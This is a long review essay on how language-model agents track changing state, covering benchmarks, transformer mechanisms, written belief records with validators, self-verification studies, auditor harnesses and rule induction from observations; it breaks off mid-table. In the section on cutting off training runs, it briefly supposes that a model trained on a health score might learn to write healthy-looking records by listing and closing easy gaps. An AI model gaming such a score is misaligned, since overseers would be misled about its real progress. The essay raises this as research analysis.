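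Stronger models also cope with longer logs. Guo and Guo found that gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, was right 95 percent of the time after 256 events, a length at which the small Qwen models were guessing. At 1,024 events it was right 87 percent of the time when it read the log and 99 percent when it read an accurate summary of the current state, so having to work out the state from the log still made it less accurate.

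Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna on StateBench, a benchmark with four levels of difficulty. Each problem gives starting values for a few variables, followed by up to 64,000 changes to them, and the model has to work out the final values.

| What the changes do | Example | Result for the newest models |
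|---|---|---|
| Repeat the starting value | Set x to 8 again | Strong |
| Replace the value | Set x to 37 | Strong |
| Adjust the old value | Add 3 to x, starting again from 0 at the maximum | Chance once the input reaches 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Swap two values | Exchange x and y | Chance once the input reaches 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

As in the warehouse and software-build logs, models struggle when each change depends on earlier ones. If Alice and Carol keep swapping rooms with other people, one mistake anywhere in the chain can make the final answer wrong. Petty and colleagues measured this dependence as the share of steps at which changing a variable could alter the result. The median share was 8 percent for the two easier levels and about 75 percent for the two harder ones. Many samples of ordinary Python code fell at each extreme, so the harder kind also matters outside puzzles.

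Most facts in a household are of the easier kind, since a cup's new location simply replaces its old one when someone moves it. A switch that flips with each press is harder to track because its position depends on whether the number of presses was odd or even. This may be one reason Claude had so much trouble with the switches in the Pokémon mansion. On this evidence, a current model could probably handle a much larger StatefulPuzzle than Haiku 4.5 did, but nobody has published that test.

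StateBench gives the model the whole record at once, so an agent that keeps accurate notes as it goes could succeed on a sequence that the same model gets wrong on the test. Scores also depend on wording. The smaller open models that Petty and colleagues tested scored near the maximum on easy sequences presented as special numbers hidden in an essay, but near chance on the same sequences presented as instructions for a spreadsheet. A critical size found with one wording, such as 14 for Haiku 4.5, may therefore not hold for another.

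MAGMA-Bench, which is closer to an agent's real work, has tasks that need between 10 and 90 successful robot actions. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate went up and down as tasks got longer, without a steady decline, whereas that of Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2 fell. On undisturbed tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 73.5 percent of the time with one robot and 74.3 percent with two or three. Each figure comes from about 35 tasks, so differences of several points mean little.

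GPT-6.1 Sol still failed about a quarter of these tasks. It had more trouble with interrupted work, completing only 12 of the 21 jobs it had to put aside and finish later. Only 0.09 percent of its calls sent a robot to do something that the state ruled out. It seems to lose track of what it still has to do more often than of what is possible, although a fifth of its failures were simply answers that the grading model rejected.

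### How a transformer follows a changing state

Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks that take in all their input at once and pass it through a fixed number of layers. A transformer has no built-in place to store the current state and update it after every event. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small transformers on a task like following cups in a shell game. Each instruction rearranges three or five objects, and the model has to give their current order after every instruction.

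The obvious method is to follow the objects move by move. In a transformer this would take about one layer per move, so 100 moves would need about 100 layers, far more than these models have. Another method groups the moves first:

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

Here each a is one rearrangement of the cups. "Swap cups 1 and 2" followed by "swap cups 2 and 3" has the same effect as a single larger rearrangement, which the model can compute without the cups' starting positions. One layer combines neighboring moves into pairs, the next combines those pairs into groups of four, and so on. After L layers, a group covers 2ᴸ moves, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves.

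Some of the trained models used this method. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders (60 out of 120 for five objects), and then used grouping to find the right one among the rest. Models that used the odd-even shortcut tended to do worse on long sequences. The method a model learned could depend on the order of its training examples.

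Li and colleagues used both probing and patching because a probe can read the state from the model's internal activity but can't show that the model uses it. Patching copies internal activity from one run into another, and if the answer changes, the model uses the part that was copied. The results of both methods were consistent with grouping, with or without the shortcut, and neither showed any sign of step-by-step simulation.

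The models were almost perfect up to about 100 moves, the length of their training sequences, and their accuracy dropped steeply beyond that. This can't be the same drop that Song and Cai found, because their Updater revises the notes regularly and so never has to combine hundreds of moves in a single pass. They also varied the size of the state more than the length of the record.

Petty and colleagues show that, under a common assumption in complexity theory, even an idealized transformer of fixed depth can't follow arbitrary swaps among five or more objects through sequences of every length in a single pass, though it can handle all the easier levels. A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning, which lets it work in stages. The small transformers that Petty and colleagues trained did worse than the theory allows. These models didn't fully learn the swapping problems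 even at the lengths used in training, perhaps because the problems had up to 16 variables and sequences more than twice as long as those of Li and colleagues.

We don't know whether large models use grouping when they read about a kitchen or a file system. Li and colleagues studied small models they had trained on one artificial task, and a language model may rely on a looser collection of shortcuts for ordinary text.

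### When the model has the information and acts against it

A model that represents the state correctly may still not act sensibly. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan et al., 2026) tested three open models on finding their way across a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles. The agent could see only the four squares next to it, but it had a record of everything it had seen before. Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal 12.6 percent of the time and went back and forth between the same moves in 81 percent of runs.

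A probe could recover the map from the model's internal activity with very high accuracy, even though the agent seemed to have lost track of it. Another probe could usually identify the best move. Depending on the model, this probe was right while the model chose a worse move in 34 to 58 percent of the situations tested, and the probe was wrong while the model chose a good move in less than 2 percent.

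Luo and colleagues trained their probe on 1,200 maps with the right answers, so it may have learned to work out the best move from information that the model had never combined. To test whether the information could affect the model's choices, they changed the model's internal activity during the task. Shifting the activity along the direction that the probe read had little effect. It worked better to learn how the activity naturally changes as one move becomes better than another, and then add that change. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 14 to 30 percent on 100 new maps, and that of the larger Qwen2.5-32B rose from 59 to 68 percent. A safeguard that replaced moves into known obstacles may have contributed to these gains.

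Song and Cai's agent chose badly because its notes were wrong, whereas Luo and colleagues' agents often chose badly even when the right map was available. The two failures could look the same to someone watching only the actions. More accurate notes would help Song and Cai's agent, but would do little for Luo and colleagues' agents unless writing the notes made the model use the information it already had.

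## Checking the agent's beliefs and getting it unstuck

An agent that works from notes can fail because the notes are false, or because it keeps repeating moves that make no progress. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to fix both problems while the agent is working. In their system, Progression of States (PoS), a language model keeps a written record of the world, checks each change to it, and looks for signs that the agent is stuck. They tested it on models from 2026, so their results are also evidence about whether a strong model needs such a record.

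### A record of the world and what is missing

The record lists entities, meaning the objects or agents in the task, with their states and the relations between them. If the task is to put a hot mug in a cabinet, the entities might include the mug, the microwave and the cabinet. "The microwave is closed" is a state, and "the mug is in the sink" is a relation. Each state and relation comes with a confidence score and a note of its source, which LLM-State's notes lacked.

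The record also holds the goal and two lists of gaps. An epistemic gap is something the agent still has to find out, such as where the mug is. An achievement gap is something it still has to do, such as heating the mug. The whole belief is

Bₜ = (Wₜ, G, Δᴱₜ, Δᴬₜ)

where W is the picture of the world, G is the goal, and Δᴱ and Δᴬ are the epistemic and achievement gaps. The model finds the gaps by comparing W with G. It then works on one gap until it has resolved it, and chooses each action from the record in place of the full history.

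After each action, the model drafts a new version of the record. A validator called the Belief Sentinel, which runs on the same model, examines the entries that changed. It looks for entries that contradict each other, such as a microwave listed as both open and closed, and for entries that conflict with the latest observation or earlier evidence. It receives the four most recent changes to the record for this check. It also audits the record more broadly from time to time.

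The Sentinel can't change the record directly. It sends its objections to the model that wrote the draft, and that model decides what to revise. This protects a correct entry from a mistaken objection, but it also lets the model keep an error that it holds with high confidence.

### A score for being stuck

A consistent record can still describe an agent that is getting nowhere. Luo and colleagues use the term "belief trapping" for an agent that keeps acting without making meaningful progress toward its goal. To detect it, they combine three numbers from the last eight updates, each between 0 and 1:

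- P, gap persistence, is the share of gaps open at the start of the eight updates that stayed open throughout.
- S, stagnation, is the share of updates that brought no progress.
- R, recurrence, measures how often the part of the record that matters for the current gap returns to nearly the same condition. The program compares records one, two, three and four steps apart and uses the highest rate.

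The health score is

H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

The program calculates P separately for epistemic and achievement gaps and uses the larger value. It treats the agent as trapped when H is 0.25 or less.

Suppose a robot still has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, and eight steps later it has done neither, so P is 1. It made progress at only one step, so S is 7/8, or 0.875. Half of the comparisons two steps apart found a match, the highest rate of the four, so R is 0.5. H is then 1 − 1 × 0.875 = 0.125, and PoS intervenes. If the robot had made progress at four of the eight steps, H would be 0.5 and PoS would not intervene, even though both jobs were still unfinished.

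Simpler formulas handle these cases badly. If the score depended only on the largest of the three numbers, it would flag any agent with a long job still open. If it depended on the product of all three, it would miss an agent that tries something new and useless at every step, because R would be 0. The chosen formula can still be slow to detect a stall. If the robot finishes one of its two jobs early in the eight steps and then stalls, P is 0.5. If there are also no open questions, H can't fall below 0.5 until the finished job drops out of the calculation.

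For tasks that change the world, the Sentinel judges whether a step made progress. For diagnosis tasks, a program adds up how much the agent's confidence in each inferred state or relation has changed, halves the total and counts anything above 0.30 as progress. If confidence in one explanation falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and confidence in another rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the result is 0.35, which counts as progress. An agent that keeps switching between two explanations would seem to make progress at every step, and only R would show that it was stuck.

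### Three ways of getting nowhere

Once the score shows that the agent is trapped, PoS classifies the pattern and adds a matching instruction to the agent's prompt.

| Pattern | What happens to the record | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Almost nothing changes from one step to the next | Don't repeat the action that had no effect |
| Cycle | The part that matters for the gap keeps returning to the same condition every two to four steps | Break one of the repeated transitions |
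| Drift | The record changes, but the part that matters for the gap doesn't | Go back to working on the gap |

A second instruction depends on the type of gap. For an epistemic gap, the agent has to look for evidence that would tell the possible explanations apart. For an achievement gap, it has to change something in the world that matters for the task. The instructions stay in place until the health score recovers.

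In one example, Kimi-K3 was investigating a slow inventory service in a large computer system. It couldn't tell whether requests were waiting for a database or held up in the service's own software, and searching the logs further didn't help. PoS identified a static pattern with an epistemic gap. After three more unproductive actions, the agent checked processor activity, found that it had risen during the incident, and correctly diagnosed memory pressure. Luo and colleagues note that the processor data supported the change of belief but didn't by itself establish the exact type of fault.

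The common patterns differ by task. Cycles were most frequent in ALFWorld, where an agent can walk back and forth between the same places. In medical diagnosis, 78 percent of the patterns were static. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the tailored instructions worked better on all four benchmarks than a general prompt telling the agent to recover. A trapped agent can still succeed, however. In the computer-fault test, Kimi-K3 got trapped in 74 percent of cases and GLM-5.3 in 53 percent, yet Kimi-K3 solved slightly more cases.

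### Results with three models

Besides ALFWorld, the tests covered office and data tasks from *LOCA-bench* (2026), faults in computer systems from RCA-100, and medical cases from ClinDiag. In RCA-100, the agent must name both the faulty component and the type of fault. Each cell below gives the success rate with the full history, then with PoS.

| Benchmark | Cases | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi-K3 | GLM-5.3 |
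|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 62.69% → 88.81% | 81.34% → 94.03% | 93.28% → 97.01% |
| LOCA-bench | 525 | 43.62% → 56.38% | 69.71% → 74.29% | 62.86% → 70.86% |
| RCA-100 | 103 | 24.27% → 38.83% | 36.89% → 51.46% | 32.04% → 49.51% |
| ClinDiag | 604 | 38.91% → 45.03% | 49.17% → 54.80% | 46.85% → 52.15% |

PoS also beat four other ways of managing context in all twelve comparisons. ACON compresses old history, PACE shows each part of it in more or less detail depending on its predicted relevance, and HiAgent summarizes finished subgoals. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a task record that an auditor has checked.

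The gains on ALFWorld came mostly from tasks that require changing an object's condition. With Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS completed 35 more tasks than the full-history agent, and 29 of those involved cleaning, heating or cooling something. This fits the earlier finding that an agent kept cleaning the same object when its state omitted which objects were clean.

On RCA-100, PoS with Qwen3.7-Plus found the faulty component slightly less often than the full-history agent, in 67.96 percent of cases against 68.93 percent. The whole gain came from identifying the type of fault, where accuracy rose from 26.21 to 39.81 percent. A fault usually causes several symptoms that the agent sees at different times, so listing them together under the component they concern probably helps the agent identify the type.

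### Would a strong model do as well with its full history?

The alternative to these methods is to give a capable model everything that has happened and let it work out the state. *Putting It All into Context* (2025) made an early case for this, reporting that long-context models with the whole environment in their input and no tools outperformed more complex agent designs by 3 to 6 percent on software engineering tasks. A full history also leaves nothing out, but Chittepu and colleagues note that the model has to keep finding the relevant facts in it.

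ALFWorld seems to support this view. PoS added 26 points for Qwen3.7-Plus but fewer than 4 for GLM-5.3, which did best of the three models when given its full history. However, GLM-5.3 had only nine failures left to fix. PoS cut Qwen3.7-Plus's failures from 50 to 15, Kimi-K3's from 25 to 8 and GLM-5.3's from 9 to 4, reductions of 70, 68 and 56 percent. As a share of failures, the benefit shrinks much less for stronger models. The GLM-5.3 result could also be luck. Even if PoS fixed five tasks and broke none, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in 16.

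The harder benchmarks are more informative because no model was close to a perfect score. On RCA-100, PoS added about 15 points for Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi-K3 and more than 17 for GLM-5.3. On ClinDiag, it added between 5 and 6 points for each model. So the stronger models still benefited on tasks they often got wrong. However, none of the three is as capable as the best models of late 2026, which might benefit less from PoS.

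The rival view is right about many other designs. On LOCA-bench, PACE and HiAgent did 17 to 28 points worse than the raw history with every model. On ClinDiag with GLM-5.3, all four alternatives did worse too. Some of these comparisons may be unfair to the methods, because Luo and colleagues had to rebuild PACE from its published description and ran ACON without the guidelines it normally learns from earlier failures.

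Other experiments found that added structure can hurt. In *Beyond pass@1*, a notepad helped none of ten open models on long tasks and clearly hurt several. The models kept adding entries, and the growing notepad took up room in every later prompt. In *LOCA-bench*, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse inside Anthropic's agent framework than without it, apparently because it launched helper agents that filled its context with irrelevant material. *MAPLE* (2026) gave phone-using agents a playbook of rules from past experience. The playbook helped weaker models, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash gained little and sometimes did worse. None of these designs keeps a record of the present state and corrects it at every step, so these results are poor evidence about PoS.

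Removing the Sentinel's consistency checks gives a better test of written state. Without the checks, the written state did no better than the full history on LOCA-bench. Kimi-K3 scored 67.43 percent with the written state and 69.71 percent with the history, while GLM-5.3 scored 62.67 and 62.86 percent. On RCA-100, however, the unchecked written state still beat the history by about 12 points for Kimi-K3 and 16 for GLM-5.3. A written state seems to help capable models most when they have to combine scattered evidence. Errors in it can cancel the benefit when the task is mainly to carry out a long series of operations.

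The length of the task description also matters. LOCA-bench can describe the same kind of task in 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. At 256,000 tokens, PoS beat the best alternative by 10.67 to 16 percentage points, or 8 to 12 of the 75 cases.

A written record can also help a weaker model narrow the gap with a stronger one. With full histories, Qwen3.7-Plus trailed GLM-5.3 by 31 points on ALFWorld, but with PoS it trailed by 8. *AgentSpec* (2026) found a similar effect in simulated deliveries. Well-chosen designs let smaller models approach the performance of stronger ones, and memory helped only when it was structured.

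An agent can keep both notes and its full history. The system in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) summarizes its context when it gets too long but saves the complete record in a log that the agent can search. Across five kinds of task, it was more accurate than methods that kept only summaries. On 40 desktop-computer tasks, the structured state in *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026) raised the average share of the work that agents completed, but they fully finished nine tasks, the same number as the standard agent.

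### What the extra tokens buy

On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used 1.8 million tokens per case, 5.06 times as many as the full-history agent's roughly 356,000. The part of PoS that chooses actions used 21 percent fewer tokens than the full-history agent, but updating the record took another 697,000 and the Sentinel took 822,000.

PoS solved 40 of the 103 cases and the full-history agent solved 25. PoS used an average of nearly 10 million extra tokens for each of the 15 additional correct diagnoses. That may be worthwhile when an outage is costing a company thousands of dollars a minute, but not for a task like finding a mug.

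The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the record from the benefit of more computation. With the same number of tokens, a full-history agent could work through each case five times and submit the most common answer. Removing parts of PoS gives a little evidence that the design matters. Without the steps that diagnose trapping and recover from it, the system used only 9 percent fewer tokens but solved five fewer cases, a difference too small to be conclusive.

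In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a small change to the instructions of an agent running on a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its average scores in 11 of 12 comparisons on puzzles and mazes, but the agent used more tokens. This paper also doesn't determine whether the agent used its information better or just reasoned more.

### How far a model can catch its own errors

PoS uses the same model to write and check the record, so the Sentinel, like Guidance Gemini, may share the errors it is meant to catch. Research on models that check answers suggests this happens often.

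Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on problems with known answers. They measured a checker's value as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model gets 60 percent of its answers right and, when checking them, accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 80 percent of the wrong ones. Then 63 percent of the accepted answers are right (0.54/(0.54 + 0.32)), a gain of only 3 points. A different model that accepts the same share of right answers but only 40 percent of the wrong ones would raise the figure to 77 percent. In the tests, models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of unrelated models. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own mistakes.

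A fresh context doesn't remove this tendency. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each answer. Each model was still more likely to accept an error if it had made that error itself.

However, a different model isn't always a better reviewer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents. The same model in a new session and a strong model from another company did not differ significantly as reviewers, but they found partly different errors. Together, one review from each found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two same-model reviews combined found 42.7 percent. Some of the same-model records could not be verified, and two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair.

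Agents that can run tests have better evidence, but they still miss many errors. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents almost always checked their first complete solution. When they reported an error, they were right 93 percent of the time, but they detected only 61 percent of wrong solutions and repaired about half of those. When a check found no error, the solution was correct only 52 percent of the time, so passing an agent's own check is weak evidence that a solution is correct.

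The Sentinel's task is easier than that of most of these checkers. It can detect that the record lists a microwave as both open and closed by comparing two lines of text, without having the right answer to the task. This may be why checking helped so much on ALFWorld, where removing it lowered Qwen3.7-Plus's score by 14.93 points, or 20 tasks. GLM-5.3 completed only three fewer tasks without it. On ClinDiag, removing the checks lowered no model's score by as much as one point. Luo and colleagues found that many wrong diagnoses there came after the agent had received correct information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it. A checker that lacks the same knowledge can't correct those errors.

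Missing entries are also hard to catch. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that models reviewing a chain of reasoning had more trouble noticing a missing step than a contradiction or an invented fact. If a record never mentions the dirty mug, checking the record for contradictions won't reveal the omission.

On tasks such as ALFWorld, the same model also judges progress, so it could miss a long and pointless search. The Sentinel counts a step as progress if it advances a plausible path toward the goal. If PoS had been running during Gemini's search for the Tea, and the Sentinel had also believed that the Tea existed, it could have counted every newly searched building as progress. S would then have been near 0, R would have been low because the agent kept visiting new places, and the health score would have stayed close to 1. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) gives some reason to expect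 such leniency. When models judged about 1,300 recorded runs of web and desktop agents, some flagged only half of the failures.

### Recording only what an auditor has confirmed

LongHorizon-Harness checks the agent's work by inspecting the computer directly. It divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor. The manager keeps the record and sets one subtask at a time but can't see or touch the computer. The executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context and reports back. The auditor then inspects the files, windows or processes, which it can read but not change. Only the auditor's findings, not the executor's report, can mark work as complete in the record. This is a broader version of a read-after-write check.

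The auditor doesn't see the executor's reasoning, so it is less likely to adopt the same mistaken beliefs. In one test, the agent had to fix the headings in a document using the word processor's own style tools. A standard Claude Code agent edited the underlying file directly, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored 0. With the harness, the executor used the required tools, the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the file, and the score was 0.89. In another test, the standard agent kept returning to an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. The harness recorded what evidence was still missing, and later executors collected it.

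On WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix desktop programs with the command line, the harness raised Qwen3.7-Plus's success rate from 51.8 to 80.7 percent. On 34 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 12 tasks with the harness and 7 without it. The second comparison isolates the harness's effect less well, because the agent with the harness could also use the command line, while the standard agent took one screen action at a time.

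On 17 game-related tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus used about three times as many tokens with the harness, but Claude Opus 4.7 used a third fewer and its average score rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model completes each subtask in fewer rounds. This is further evidence that capable models can benefit from an explicit state, at least when they would otherwise accumulate a long history of failed attempts.

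An auditor can only check a claim against something it can inspect, such as a file. It can't look up whether a patient has a rare disease or whether a database is causing slow requests. In tests by Luo and colleagues with GLM-5.3, LongHorizon-Harness did slightly worse than the raw history on both RCA-100 and ClinDiag. PoS can record an uncertain inference and revise it, but its Sentinel compares text with text, so it can miss a false report from the harness.

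### Cutting off training runs

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, deal with trapped agents during training. They measure how far a belief b is from the truth by

Ψ(b) = −log b(s*)

where b(s*) is the probability that the agent gives to the true state. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2, Ψ falls from 2.3 to 1.6. An agent is in a "belief trap" when Ψ is no longer expected to fall, whatever it does next. This definition depends on the truth, while PoS's health score depends only on the agent's own record.

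Reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome can discourage good actions when the run later fails. If an agent asks three good questions, then repeats itself for ten turns and fails, training may make it less likely to ask those questions next time. A method called T³ cuts the run when the agent stops making progress, so the useless turns no longer reduce the credit given to the earlier ones.

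Nobody can observe Ψ directly in a language model, so T³ uses a substitute for each task. In a number-guessing game, it stops the run when a guess contradicts the feedback so far. In a puzzle about hidden circuits, it stops after three turns that rule out no candidates. With this rule, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the circuit puzzle rose from 61.67 to 77.83 percent under one standard training algorithm. The model also needed about a third fewer tokens to reach the same reward.

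Part of that gain came from shorter runs. When Zou and colleagues ended runs at random, with a 10 percent chance at each step, accuracy reached 69 percent. With a 50 percent chance, accuracy fell to 13.17 percent because most runs ended before the agent had learned much. Stopping at the right moment therefore accounts for roughly half the improvement.

T³ doesn't help an agent that gets stuck after training, whereas PoS intervenes during the run. The two could be combined by using PoS's health score to decide when to end a training run in a household or a file system, where no program can list the remaining possibilities. But a model trained with this score might learn to write records that look healthy, for example by listing easy gaps and closing them.

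## Recovering a transition model from text after all

PoS and LongHorizon-Harness both use a language model after every step to work out what the last action changed. The model could instead write the rules down once, as a program that keeps track of the state. But a program applies a wrong rule as consistently as a right one, so it matters a lot where the rules come from.

### A game compiled from a paragraph of rules

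In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) began with the complete written rules of FLUX, a two-player game they invented. The game starts with the numbers 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 in a row. On each turn, a player picks one number and either doubles it or halves it, rounding down. A number that reaches zero disappears. One player, the Shrinker, wins if only one number is left, and the other, the Amplifier, wins if the total goes above 20. If neither has happened by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers are left, and the Amplifier wins otherwise.

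A language model wrote a Python simulator from these rules. The researchers then trained agents in it for 30,000 games with Q-learning, which learns from repeated play how good each move is in each position. In 600 games against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the trained agents won 79 percent and the language models won 11 percent. The paper attributes the remaining games to invalid moves.

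The harness showed the language models the current row at every turn, so they had nothing to remember, although Alaswad and colleagues suggest that the models lost track of the state. One typical mistake was to double a large number when the total was already close to 20, which is a failure to add up five visible numbers. If the row is 4, 1, 6, 2, 4, for example, the total is 17, and a Shrinker who doubles a 4 loses at once. The models also sometimes picked positions that no longer existed. Earlier rows stay in the conversation, so these could be outdated-fact errors, but the experiment can't distinguish them from carelessness.

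The comparison is also uneven because only one side had practiced, for 30,000 games. Another result in the same paper shows that the win rate reveals little about transition models. A simple hand-written player, which looked one move ahead and had no access to the simulator, played the Amplifier against the trained Shrinker and won all 1,000 games. The language models won 10 to 16 percent in that role, about as often as a player making random moves. These models, which were old by May 2026, clearly played badly, but the cause could be poor planning rather than a poor transition model.

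A fairer test would let the language model try moves in the simulator before choosing one, or give the simulator to a search program with no prior training. Code World Models, an earlier system, takes the second approach. It translates a game's rules into Python and searches through possible moves.

Alaswad and colleagues call their experiment an illustrative case study and write that one simplified, fully observable game can't show that the gap exists elsewhere. The experiment does show that a language model can compile clear and complete rules into working code.

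### Guessing the rules from what happened

Most worlds don't come with complete rules. WorldCoder, a system from 2024, has a language model write the rules as code and correct them against what happened, but it assumes that the agent can see the whole state. POMDP Coder, from 2025, allows for hidden state but is given that state after each episode, information a household robot wouldn't have about drawers it didn't open.

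*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its system, Pinductor, gives a language model a description of the task, a few recorded episodes (ten in most tasks) and a list of the fields that make up a state. The model then writes four functions that specify how an episode starts, what each action changes, what the agent sees and what earns a reward. The first three supply the starting belief, T and O that the belief formula needs.

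Without the hidden states, Pinductor can't check the transition function directly. It tests whether the functions together can explain the record. It draws ten possible starting states from the program, runs each one forward through the recorded actions, and compares what the agent should have seen with what it did see. Each guess gets a weight

w ∝ exp(−d/κ)

where d is the distance between the predicted and actual observations, and κ sets how harshly to treat a mismatch. In the grid worlds, this works out to about r¹⁵, where r is the share of visible squares that the guess predicts correctly, provided the agent's direction and load are also right. With eight squares in view, one wrong square cuts the weight to 0.13 and two cut it to 0.013. Guesses with more weight are more likely to survive to the next step. A program scores well if its surviving guesses keep matching the record.

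The language model then revises the code based on where the predictions failed. A planner uses one of the best programs to choose actions while maintaining a belief over possible states. Pinductor revises the program again after each test episode.

### Where one call was enough

Because the result is code, Six and colleagues could compare it with the real environment in every reachable state. They call a program exact if its transition, reward and observation functions all match. The table shows how many programs they found to be exact after a single call, alongside the share of games won. Qwen 3.6 Plus generated all the programs.

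| Task | Exact after one call | Games won after one call | Games won with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 43 of 50 | 30% | 100% |
| Goal in a random corner | 42 of 49 | 14% | 83% |
| Four rooms | 40 of 49 | 5% | 80% |
| Stacking blocks | 44 of 50 | 49% | 60% |
| Wall of lava with a gap | 5 of 50 | 8% | 83% |
| Key and locked door | 5 of 46 | 11% | 53% |
| Minesweeper | 0 of 149, all sizes | 14% (easy) | 67% (easy) |

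By this count, one call was enough to get the rules right in the first four tasks, while the lava and locked-door tasks needed refinement. But after one call, agents with good rules rarely played well. In the four-room task, most programs were exact, yet the agent lost 95 percent of its games. The limits of belief tracking and planning, which Six and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because an agent given the true rules won 80 percent of its games with the same tracker and planner.

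A more likely cause is the function that sets how an episode starts, which the count of exact programs leaves out. An agent can know exactly what "forward" does and still fail to find the goal if it begins with the wrong idea of where the goal might be. The block task fits this explanation, because its description gives the starting arrangement in detail and a single call came closest to the full method on that task.

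The block figure looks too high. When the researchers sent one identical request 50 times, only 18 of the programs were exact, and 14 of 25 were exact when they varied the random seed. In the full experiment, agents with exact block programs won 95 percent of their games and the others won none, so a 49 percent win rate after one call suggests that about half of the programs were exact.

The method also depends on the language model. With the much weaker Qwen3 14B, the agent won 10 percent of lava games and no locked-door games. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well as Qwen 3.6 Plus.

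### One wrong rule at the edge of the row

In the block task, a gripper moves along three columns and has to stack six numbered blocks in order. It sees only the stack in its current column and the block it is holding. If it tries to move past the end of the row, it stays where it is. The 15 recorded episodes never show this, because they came from an optimal solver, which doesn't make moves that have no effect.

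The record therefore fits equally well with a rule that the gripper stops at the edge and a rule that it wraps around to the other end. Two of ten runs began play with the wrap-around rule and kept it throughout. Three others began with a correct program and picked up the false rule in later revisions, and only one of those three ended with a correct program. The false rule affects a sixth of all combinations of state and action, and no agent using it scored anything. With this rule, the planner's model contains a shortcut that doesn't exist. Among agents using the rule, 38 percent of actions changed nothing, compared with 6 percent among agents with exact programs.

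Unlike Gemini looking for the Tea, these agents repeatedly encountered evidence against their rule. After a failed shortcut, the gripper's observation would usually still show the same stack. The scoring may have diluted that evidence, since it averages over all episodes and the original 15 contained no information about the edge. Pinductor also picks at random among programs with nearly the best score, so a wrong program can replace a right one.

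POMDP Coder, which learned the hidden states, won every block game. In the grid worlds, the two systems did about equally well.

An incorrect program isn't always harmful. In the lava task, walking into lava ends the episode, but half of the final programs treated lava as a wall that the agent can't enter. Agents using those programs averaged 0.457, against 0.514 for those using exact programs. Under either rule, walking into lava gains nothing, so the planner avoids it. The false rule would become dangerous if the agent had a reason to wait, because walking into lava would look like a safe way to stand still.

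### What the model recovered without labels

Six and colleagues also tested how much the language model could learn from the record alone. They showed it sequences of actions and observations from seven tasks, without the task description, the rewards, the name of the software or any sign of when an episode ended, and asked it to describe the world that had produced the data.

In all three runs of the blocks game, it worked out that six objects were in stacks, that one action picked up the top object and another put it down, and that the agent could see only one stack at a time. This is the best evidence that it was learning from the data, because the researchers had written this version of the game themselves. In most runs of the locked-door task, it identified the key, the two conditions of the door and the action that opened it.

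The language model never identified lava as a hazard, since the data no longer showed that lava ended the episode. It misidentified Minesweeper as a card game or an abstract puzzle. It also often labeled the marker showing the agent's position as an object or scenery.

Describing a world is easier than writing a program that an agent can plan with. In the normal setup, the model gets a good deal of help from the list of object types, which for the grid worlds includes "lava", "key" and "locked_door", and from code comments that explain what each action is for. Without any task description, the agent's average score fell from 0.58 to 0.38 in the random-corner task and from 0.59 to zero in the lava task. In the block task, when a neutral sentence replaced the description, only three of ten programs could run.

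### Listening for the tiger

Once an agent has a transition model and a sensor model, it can calculate how to update its belief. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) compares this method with having a language model write its belief in words, using a standard test problem in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other door earns 10. Listening loses 1 point and gives the tiger's location correctly 85 percent of the time.

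The agent starts at 50 percent for each door. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves those numbers alone. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, its belief in "left" becomes

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

If it now opened the right-hand door, it would expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, a loss of 6.5 points. A second "left" reading raises the belief to 0.7225/0.745, or about 0.97, and the expected result of opening the door to a gain of 6.7 points. Listening a second time is worth the one-point penalty. If the second reading is "right", the belief goes back to 0.5.

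In the Belief-State Engine, a program does this arithmetic and gives GPT-4o only the resulting probabilities, not the history. A second version of the agent wrote its own belief in ordinary language, and a third received only the latest reading. Each version played 40 games.

| What GPT-4o acts on | Games won | Average number of times it listened | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
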